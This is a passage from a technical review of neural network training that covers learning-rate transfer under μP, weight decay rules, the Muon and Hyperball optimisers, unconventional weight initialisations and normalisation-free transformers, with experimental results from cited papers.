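| μP with independent decay | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.792 |
| No μP, 10% linear warmup | 0.008 | 0.004 | 2.785 |
| No μP, 50% linear warmup | 0.016 | 0.004 | 2.808 |
| No μP, extra factor from the formula | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.800 |
| No μP, extra exponential factor | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.808 |

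Both extra warmup factors restored the transfer of the learning rate, but a longer linear warmup did not. Kosson and colleagues suspect that linear schedules rise too fast at first, before the alignment ratio has fallen. With the extra factors, training was still somewhat less stable at high learning rates than with μP. The lowest loss at this width came from the plain run, with neither μP nor extra warmup, at half the learning rate.

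Image networks needed the extra warmup even less. Kosson and colleagues trained 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet with AdamW, at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. The alignment ratio again stopped depending on width, and learning rates transferred better with independent decay than with standard decay. Without μP's scaling, a linear warmup over 1% of training gave similar stability and transfer, though slightly lower accuracy. Transfer was worse overall than in the language models. Under independent decay, wider networks needed lower learning rates to minimise the training loss but higher ones to minimise the validation loss, which suggests that a high learning rate also regularises the network.

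These experiments apply μP's learning-rate scaling to standard initialisation instead of using the full μP scheme, and nearly all of them use AdamW. Kosson and colleagues call the central premise that equal feature change leads to equal best learning rates a heuristic without guarantees. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate converges under μP as width grows, but Kosson and colleagues used batches far larger than the width in their runs.

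### How much credit does weight decay deserve?

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, dispute how central weight decay is. They identified four differences between μP and standard scaling in transformers and tested all 16 combinations. The learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, mattered most. Standard scaling divides every learning rate by the width, including this one, although the embedding layer looks up a vector and does not sum over the width. Restoring the higher rate made standard scaling match μP on their three measures of transfer. Their most stable set-ups also transferred well without weight decay, and weight decay could not fix an unstable one.

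The two studies vary different things. Kalra and Barkeshli compare two schemes that both divide the hidden layers' learning rate by the width and keep ηλ constant when they use weight decay, so their comparison can't show whether hidden layers need μP's scaling. Kosson and colleagues kept the embedding layer's learning rate the same at every width, which already includes the correction that Kalra and Barkeshli found decisive. The studies also use different standards. Kalra and Barkeshli count a set-up as good if the best learning rate is predictable and small errors in it do little harm, even if that rate changes with width. Weight decay made the loss more predictable in their runs of 10,000 steps, but it also worsened the loss they projected for very wide models.

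*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) studies networks that hold their weight vectors at a fixed length. A constant relative update would require a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, and μP's full alignment requires 1/n. The paper's experiments support an intermediate rate, proportional to n^(−3/4). The alignment ratio may therefore not be exactly 1 in every architecture.

How λ should grow with width is also unsettled. The table compares three rules for AdamW when the width grows m-fold and the learning rate falls to η/m.

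| Rule | Decay strength | Equilibrium relative update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | λ | Falls as 1/√m |
| Square root, from *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) | λ√m | Falls as 1/m^¼ |
| Independent | λm | Constant |

Qiu and colleagues found that making ηλ proportional to 1/width was nearly optimal. For AdamW, this is the standard rule that failed in Kosson and colleagues' runs. The length of training probably explains the difference. Kosson and colleagues trained every width for the same number of steps, while Qiu and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more data. Weight decay takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to replace old weights with new updates, so a longer run needs a smaller ηλ to keep this time the same fraction of training. Kalra and Barkeshli agree that a constant ηλ is inadequate when training length grows with model size. Very short runs may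 gain nothing from weight decay. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports no significant benefit in runs of 2,000 steps.

### Muon and fixed weight norms

Muon avoids much of the alignment problem. It takes the running average of a matrix's gradients and sets all its non-zero singular values to about 1. For a square layer of width n, the resulting update is close to an orthogonal matrix, which has length √n and preserves the length of every input. The update's alignment is therefore about 1/√n for any input throughout training, the same as for random weights. This keeps the alignment ratio at about 1 from the first step, so there is no early peak for μP or warmup to correct. Kosson and colleagues suggest that this may be why Muon needs less warmup. *Extending μP* (2026) derives that Muon's learning rate needs no further scaling with width once the update includes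 a factor for the matrix's shape.

In practice the transfer is imperfect. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that the best learning rate moved more with width under Muon than under Adam in a Llama model. It also moved in a GPT-2 model, but the loss was so flat around the optimum that the shift made little difference to the loss. Qiu and colleagues saw the best rate drift upwards for related optimisers that fix the root mean square of the update's entries instead of its largest singular value. They attribute the drift to the theory's assumption that batches are small relative to width. Large batches spread updates over many directions, so for the same root mean square, the largest singular value is smaller than the theory predicts. Dividing by the measured largest singular value reduced the drift.

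Muon does not by itself keep the weights at a steady size. Its updates have a fixed size, as Adam's roughly do, so the equilibrium ρ² is again proportional to η/λ and falls whenever the schedule lowers η. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, observed this in a 932-million-parameter model, whose weights peaked in size early and then shrank steadily. Multiplying λ by η/η_max, where η_max is the peak learning rate, cancels η from the formula. With this change, the weights settled at a roughly constant size, and the model reached the original run's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

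Weight decay can also affect training long after it stops. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), a model with 162 million parameters trained for 16,000 steps, with decay only during the first 7,000. It was behind a run without decay at step 8,000 but ahead by step 14,400, and it finished with a lower loss than the best run with constant decay. This may be because early decay leaves smaller weights, which allow larger relative updates later.

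*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hyperball, which fixes the weight norms directly instead of relying on the equilibrium. After every step, it rescales each weight matrix in the attention and MLP layers to its initial norm R, and it gives every update a length of ηR. With Hyperball, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 between 4 and 512 layers, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with ordinary weight decay. Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% more token-efficient than AdamW, while Muon with weight decay was about 10% more token-efficient than AdamW.

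Hyperball starts from weights of variance 1/n_in, so it keeps them at a variance-preserving scale throughout training. This does not show that the scale itself helps. Wen and colleagues point out that a learned gain can absorb any change in R, and the update is also proportional to R, so the relative update is η for every choice of R.

Fixing the weight norm can also remove the need for warmup. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that a language model with 181 million parameters and fixed weight norms reached a lower loss without warmup than with it, because the relative update was controlled from the first step. The learning-rate schedule still matters later in training. In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that Muon with Hyperball learned more slowly at first than Muon alone, but later overtook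 it. They reproduced part of this pattern by changing only the learning rate at each step to match the other optimiser's rate of rotation, and concluded that the two differ mainly in the size of their steps rather than their direction.

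## How closely must the rules be followed?

If normalisation, skip connections and weight decay control a network's scale, the network should also train from starting weights that violate the rules' assumptions. Several groups have tested this by breaking the assumptions. Their networks did not need random or independent weights, provided that something made the neurons in a layer differ from one another. Weights with a non-zero mean also worked, but only after a new calculation. Many scales work, though how many depends on the architecture and the optimiser.

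### Starting with almost every weight at zero

In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) built an image network called ConstNet in which all the features of a layer start identical. Its first layer averages the colour channels into identical copies. The output layer starts at zero, and so does every convolution with a skip connection around it. The weights of these convolutions have zero variance, but the skip connections carry the signal past them, so the signal neither grows nor shrinks with depth.

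Zero weights can still learn, because a weight's gradient is its input times the back-propagated gradient at its neuron, and neither factor contains the weight. On the first step only the output layer changes, since its zero weights block the gradient to the layers below. After that, the skip connections carry both an input and a gradient to each convolution. This works only because each skip connection in ConstNet bypasses a single convolution. If it bypassed two zero-weight convolutions in a row, the first would receive no gradient and the second no input, so neither would ever change.

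Identical features are a more serious obstacle, because neurons that start out identical normally stay identical during training. Blumenfeld and colleagues tested this by training ConstNet on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs.

| Starting weights | Other conditions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| He rule | Ordinary GPU arithmetic | 95.40% |
| Almost all zero | Ordinary GPU arithmetic | 95.37% |
| Almost all zero | 1% dropout | 95.46% |
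| Almost all zero | Exactly repeatable arithmetic | 24.79% |

The second row differs from the last only because of rounding errors. A computer rounds every sum, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order of its terms. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many terms in parallel, and by default their order can vary. Two features that should receive the same update then receive updates that differ by roughly one part in 17 million.

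Such a tiny difference is enough because the symmetric state is unstable. Once two features differ, their gradients also differ, which drives the features further apart. A difference of one part in 17 million reaches full size after 24 doublings. If it grew by only 1% per step, this would take about 1,700 steps, or four epochs. In the experiments, networks that started at zero were typically a few epochs behind those initialised with the He rule. In almost all layers, the correlations between features later settled at similar values in both groups of networks.

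The zero start is less robust in other ways. Some runs that relied on rounding errors stayed at 10% accuracy for an unpredictable number of epochs, and training failed at high learning rates where networks with He weights still trained. Deliberately adding a little randomness is safer. In an earlier paper, *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (2019), the same researchers filled the hidden layer of a small MNIST network with copies of a few random neurons. Accuracy fell as the number of distinct neurons fell, even though the random output weights gave the copies different gradients. Mixing 1% of independent random weights into each copy eliminated this loss of accuracy.

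### Differences also have to spread

A source of noise is not always enough. Blumenfeld and colleagues built a second network, LeakyNet, whose layers initially pass the signal on unchanged, without using skip connections. Each of 13 convolutions can do this either by copying every channel separately or by replacing every channel with the average of all of them. The two methods give exactly the same output while the channels are identical, so the usual analysis of signals cannot distinguish them. But averaging removes most of any small difference that appears between channels, in both the forward and the backward pass.

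| Averaging layers, out of 13 | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% |
| 1 | 94.3% |
| 3 | 93.5% |
| 5 | 87.9% |
| 7 | 44.9% |
| 13 | 29.8% |

The same network reached 95.6% from random He weights. Independent random weights thus have the benefit of making neurons different throughout the network from the start, so these differences don't have to grow and spread during training. The variance calculation leaves out this benefit.

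### Deterministic patterns

Neurons can also differ without any randomness. Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2025), in *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start*, fill each weight matrix with sine waves. In a layer with n inputs and m outputs, the weight from input j to neuron i is

w_ij = a sin(2πij/n + 2πi/m)

The value of a is chosen to give the weights the same variance as the Glorot rule, but the weights are far from independent. In a layer with equally many inputs and outputs, the formula makes neuron n − i the exact negative of neuron i, so at the start of training the layer responds to only about half of the possible input directions.

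The weights into each neuron normally add up to zero, which helps when the inputs share a positive mean. A neuron whose weights had a large positive sum would then be active for nearly every input, as in the deep ReLU networks whose sample variance shrinks. In the last feed-forward layer of an untrained image transformer, about 52% of neurons under the Glorot rule were positive for more than 80% or fewer than 20% of the inputs. With sine-wave initialisation, the share was 0.2%.

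Fernández-Hernández and colleagues trained five kinds of model with up to three optimisers each, giving 11 combinations. Initialising with sine waves beat the default initialisation in every combination, by 4.9 percentage points on average, though another alternative did even better in five of them. The largest gain was in a residual network trained with plain SGD on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy rose from 37.3% to 51.9%. With AdamW, the same network reached 67.5% with the default initialisation and 71.0% with sine waves. None of the runs used a learning-rate schedule, so a well-tuned training setup might narrow these gaps.

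The choice of pattern seems to matter little. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, compared four families of nearly perpendicular patterns, with 20 runs each, in a network that classifies heart rhythms. The average AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, ranged only from 0.955 to 0.959, with no significant difference between the families. On seven medical image tasks, the patterns did about as well as random He weights. In some layers only 14 of 512 filters were distinct at the start, but the copies soon diverged during training.

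Scale mattered much more in the same work. Shkolnikov multiplied the last layer of each residual branch by a constant and measured the AUC after training.

| Factor on the residual branch | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 0.961 |
| 0.42 | 0.928 |
| 1 | 0.462 |

The value 0.42 comes from a formula for random weights, which evidently does not apply to these patterns. At a factor of 1, the gradients exploded and the network did no better than guessing.

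### Weights that cannot average zero

The zero mean is harder to give up. An input-convex network is one whose output curves only upwards as its input changes, like a bowl. Such networks are useful in optimisation problems, as in Wang and Strbac (2025), *Regional Frequency-Constrained Planning for the Optimal Sizing of Power Systems*. To guarantee this shape, every layer after the first must have weights of zero or more, so their mean is above zero unless every weight is zero.

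To see the effect, write each weight as the mean μ plus a deviation. The pre-activation of neuron i is then

s_i = μ Σₖ xₖ + Σₖ (w_ik − μ) xₖ + b

The usual calculation covers only the second term. The first term is the same for every neuron in the layer, and it can be large. In the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 ReLU inputs of mean 0.4, if we remove the minus signs from the He weights, they average 0.036. The first term is then about 14, compared with an intended standard deviation of 1. In the next layers, almost every pre-activation is positive, and each layer multiplies the signal by about 36.

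Hoedt and Klambauer (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, redo the calculation with means and covariances. A negative bias cancels the average of the shared term. It cannot cancel the term's variation, which makes the neurons of a layer correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the shared term supplies a fraction ρ of the variance, and the deviations must supply the rest. For N inputs this means

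½ N Var(w) = 1 − ρ

Because the weights are non-negative, ρ cannot be zero, the value that would restore the He rule. At ρ = 1 all neurons would compute the same thing. Hoedt and Klambauer chose ρ = ½ as a compromise, which gives a weight variance of 1/N. Keeping ρ the same from layer to layer then determines the mean. For 1,000 inputs and pre-activations of variance 1, the mean weight is 0.0019, the standard deviation 0.032 and the bias −0.74. Non-negative weights with a mean so far below their standard deviation must have a very lopsided distribution. Hoedt and Klambauer use a log-normal one, in which the median weight is only about 0.0001 and a few large weights carry most of the signal.

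They tested the new initialisation in networks with five hidden layers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, input-convex networks with the new initialisation learned much like ordinary networks during the first ten epochs, while those with the default initialisation could not reach the same training loss. On MNIST every version reached a similar accuracy, so the effects of a poor initialisation may not show on an easy task. In predicting whether molecules are toxic, the average AUC rose from 0.783 to 0.806.

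The derivation still assumes that pre-activations are normally distributed. Hoedt and Klambauer found that this was not true in their networks, but the result was useful anyway. An approximate calculation is evidently good enough if it includes the largest effect, which here is the shared term.

### How wrong the scale can be

Han (2025), in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, initialised all the weights of a small ReLU network with the same standard deviation and tried 25 values between 0.0001 and 10. Han trained the network, which had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 32 neurons, on MNIST for ten epochs using Adam. The network trained well with standard deviations between about 0.01 and 0.1, failed to start learning below 0.001 and became unstable above 1.

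The good range is wider than it looks, because the effects of the four weight matrices on the output multiply. The He rule would give these matrices standard deviations of 0.05, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Compared with He weights, weights at the upper end of the range make the output about 6 times smaller, and those at the lower end make it about 56,000 times smaller. The network trains at both ends because it is shallow and Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradients. A sweep with plain SGD or many more layers would probably have found a narrower range.

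### Small weights in language models

Normalisation allows still larger departures from the rules. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave each weight a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs. With γ = 0.5 the variance is 1/d, which satisfies the forward condition for linear layers. With γ = 1 it is 1/d², which is 2,048 times smaller in a layer with 2,048 inputs. Weights this small would shrink the signal to almost nothing in a network without normalisation, but a transformer normalises the input to every block.

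Smaller initial weights gave better models. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Hang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to two parts of the architecture.

RMSNorm adds a small constant, ε, usually 10⁻⁵, to the mean square of its input to avoid dividing by zero. With d = 2,048 and γ = 1, the token embeddings start with a mean square of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, far below ε. ε therefore dominates the divisor, and the output is about 0.15 in size instead of 1. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹² lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 at γ = 1 and by only 0.001 at γ = 0.5.

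The other is the attention sink, transformers' tendency to direct much of their attention to the first token. Small initial weights made it stronger. Hang and colleagues added gated attention, which multiplies the output of each attention head by a learned factor between 0 and 1. This lowered the loss by a further 0.047 at γ = 1, compared with 0.004 at γ = 0.5. With both changes, small weights have an advantage of about 0.08 in loss at this size. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 22.5 to 25.0.

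This comparison doesn't separate the effect of smaller weights from the effect of larger steps relative to those weights. Hang and colleagues list one peak learning rate per model size and don't report retuning it for each γ. At the largest model's peak rate of 0.0002, a full-sized AdamW step is about 1% of a typical initial weight at γ = 0.5 and about 40% at γ = 1. The smaller weights may do better partly because they allow faster early learning, and a different learning rate or warmup might recover some of the gain at γ = 0.5.

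### Why even smaller weights hurt

The loss got worse again when γ rose above 1. Hang and colleagues explain this by comparing what the blocks add to the running signal with the embedding the signal starts from. Normalisation gives a block an input of length √d, whatever the initial scale. Each of the block's two weight matrices multiplies the length by about d^(½−γ), so its output has length d^(3/2−2γ). The embedding, whose entries also have size d^(−γ), has length d^(½−γ). The ratio of the two is

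d^(1−γ)

The derivation ignores constant factors and the number of layers. For d = 2,048 it gives the following values.

| γ | Standard deviation of the weights | Blocks' contribution relative to the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 0.0033 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.00049 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.00007 | 0.15 |

Above γ = 1, the blocks contribute so little that the network starts out almost copying its input and can hardly transform it early in training. The measured ratio followed the formula.

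Hang and colleagues recommend γ = 1 as a general default, but the balance point depends on the embeddings shrinking along with the weights. If the embedding entries had size 1 at every width, the same derivation would give a ratio of d^(1−2γ), which equals 1 at γ = 0.5. If balance is what matters, the best weight scale depends on the whole architecture.

### The early low-rank phase

Small initial weights also change the course of training. Hang and colleagues tracked the stable rank of the weight matrices, which is roughly the number of directions that matter. It is calculated by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. At γ = 1, the stable rank fell steeply at the start of training and then climbed, whereas at γ = 0.5 it started equally high and declined slowly.

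For example, a random 2,048-by-2,048 matrix has a stable rank of about 512 at any scale, but the effect of adding an update in a single direction, with a singular value of 1, depends on the matrix's scale. At γ = 0.5, the squared singular values of the random matrix add up to 2,048 and the largest is about 4, so the update barely changes the stable rank. At γ = 1, they add up to 1 and the largest is about 0.002, so the update dominates the matrix and the stable rank drops to about 2. It can rise again only as later updates add other directions.

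Hang and colleagues argue that this low-rank phase makes the model look for simple rules first, and that this explains its better reasoning. The gains were indeed largest on fairly difficult tokens, which often have to be inferred from context. But the experiments do not show that the phase causes the gains, because changing the initial scale also changes the early step sizes.

### Letting the optimiser choose the scale

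A good scale can also be learned. *GradInit* (Zhu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) starts from the standard random weights and multiplies each weight matrix by an adjustable number. Before training begins, it tunes these numbers so that a single step of the chosen optimiser lowers the loss as much as possible, with a limit on the size of the gradient. The tuning takes less than 1% of the training time.

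Learned scales have a large effect on accuracy early in training and a small one at the end. With batch normalisation, the 19-layer image network VGG-19 reached 47.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one epoch, compared with 12.6% under the He rule, but its final accuracy rose only from 94.4% to 95.1%. The final accuracy of a 1,202-layer residual network rose more, from 94.4% to 96.2%. An extra epoch of learning-rate warmup, without learned scales, achieved part of these final gains, reaching 94.7% for VGG-19 and 95.4% for the residual network.

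The learned scales also depended on the optimiser. Zhu and colleagues applied their method to a translation model, an early type of transformer that normally needs warmup, and could then train it without warmup using either Adam or SGD. For Adam, the method mostly shrank the residual branches throughout the network. For SGD, it put more of the reduction into the final block of the decoder, the half of the model that produces the translation. A formula based only on the numbers of inputs and outputs would give the same scales for both optimisers.

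### When normalisation is missing

Some recent transformers replace layer normalisation with a fixed S-shaped function such as tanh(αh), applied to each coordinate h of the running signal. Alekseev (2026) shows in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* that this change makes gradients more sensitive to the initial scale.

In both designs the mean square q of the running signal grows in proportion to the number of blocks passed. Layer normalisation divides by the size of the signal, so its squared slope is 1/q. The squared gradient therefore grows by a factor of about 1 + c/b at block b, where c is a constant, and the product of these factors over B blocks grows as a power of B. An S-shaped function is flat for large inputs, so only coordinates near zero pass a gradient. Their share falls as 1/√q, more slowly than 1/q, so the factor at block b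 is about 1 + c/√b and the product grows like e^(2c√B).

The initial scale affects the two results differently. Suppose we multiply all the weights by 4 except the query and key weights, which control where attention goes. With layer normalisation, the power of the depth does not change, because the blocks' contributions and the signal that divides them grow together. With an S-shaped function, Alekseev's formula for deep networks makes the exponent 16 times larger, so a squared gradient that would have grown fivefold grows by a factor of about 10¹¹.

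Alekseev tested this on image transformers with 12 blocks, trained on CIFAR-100 for 15 epochs. The version with layer normalisation trained at every scale up to four times the standard one. Versions with an S-shaped function became unstable within this range if α was large. A smaller α or a lower learning rate made them more stable, though an α of 0.1 slowed learning considerably. Each setting had only one short run, so the results can show large instabilities but not small differences in accuracy.

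Removing normalisation without a substitute is riskier. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026), 81 of 84 runs of a transformer without normalisation diverged, while five versions with normalisation never did. *Poolformer* (2025) describes a recurrent network for long sequences that would not train without normalisation, even when its initial weights were carefully chosen. With normalisation, it still performed well only when the initial weights in the last layer of each residual branch had a variance well below 1/n_in.

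Image networks can depart further from the rules. Zhu and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet without batch normalisation, using learned initial scales, and it reached 75.8% accuracy. The same kind of network with batch normalisation and the He rule reached 75.9%.
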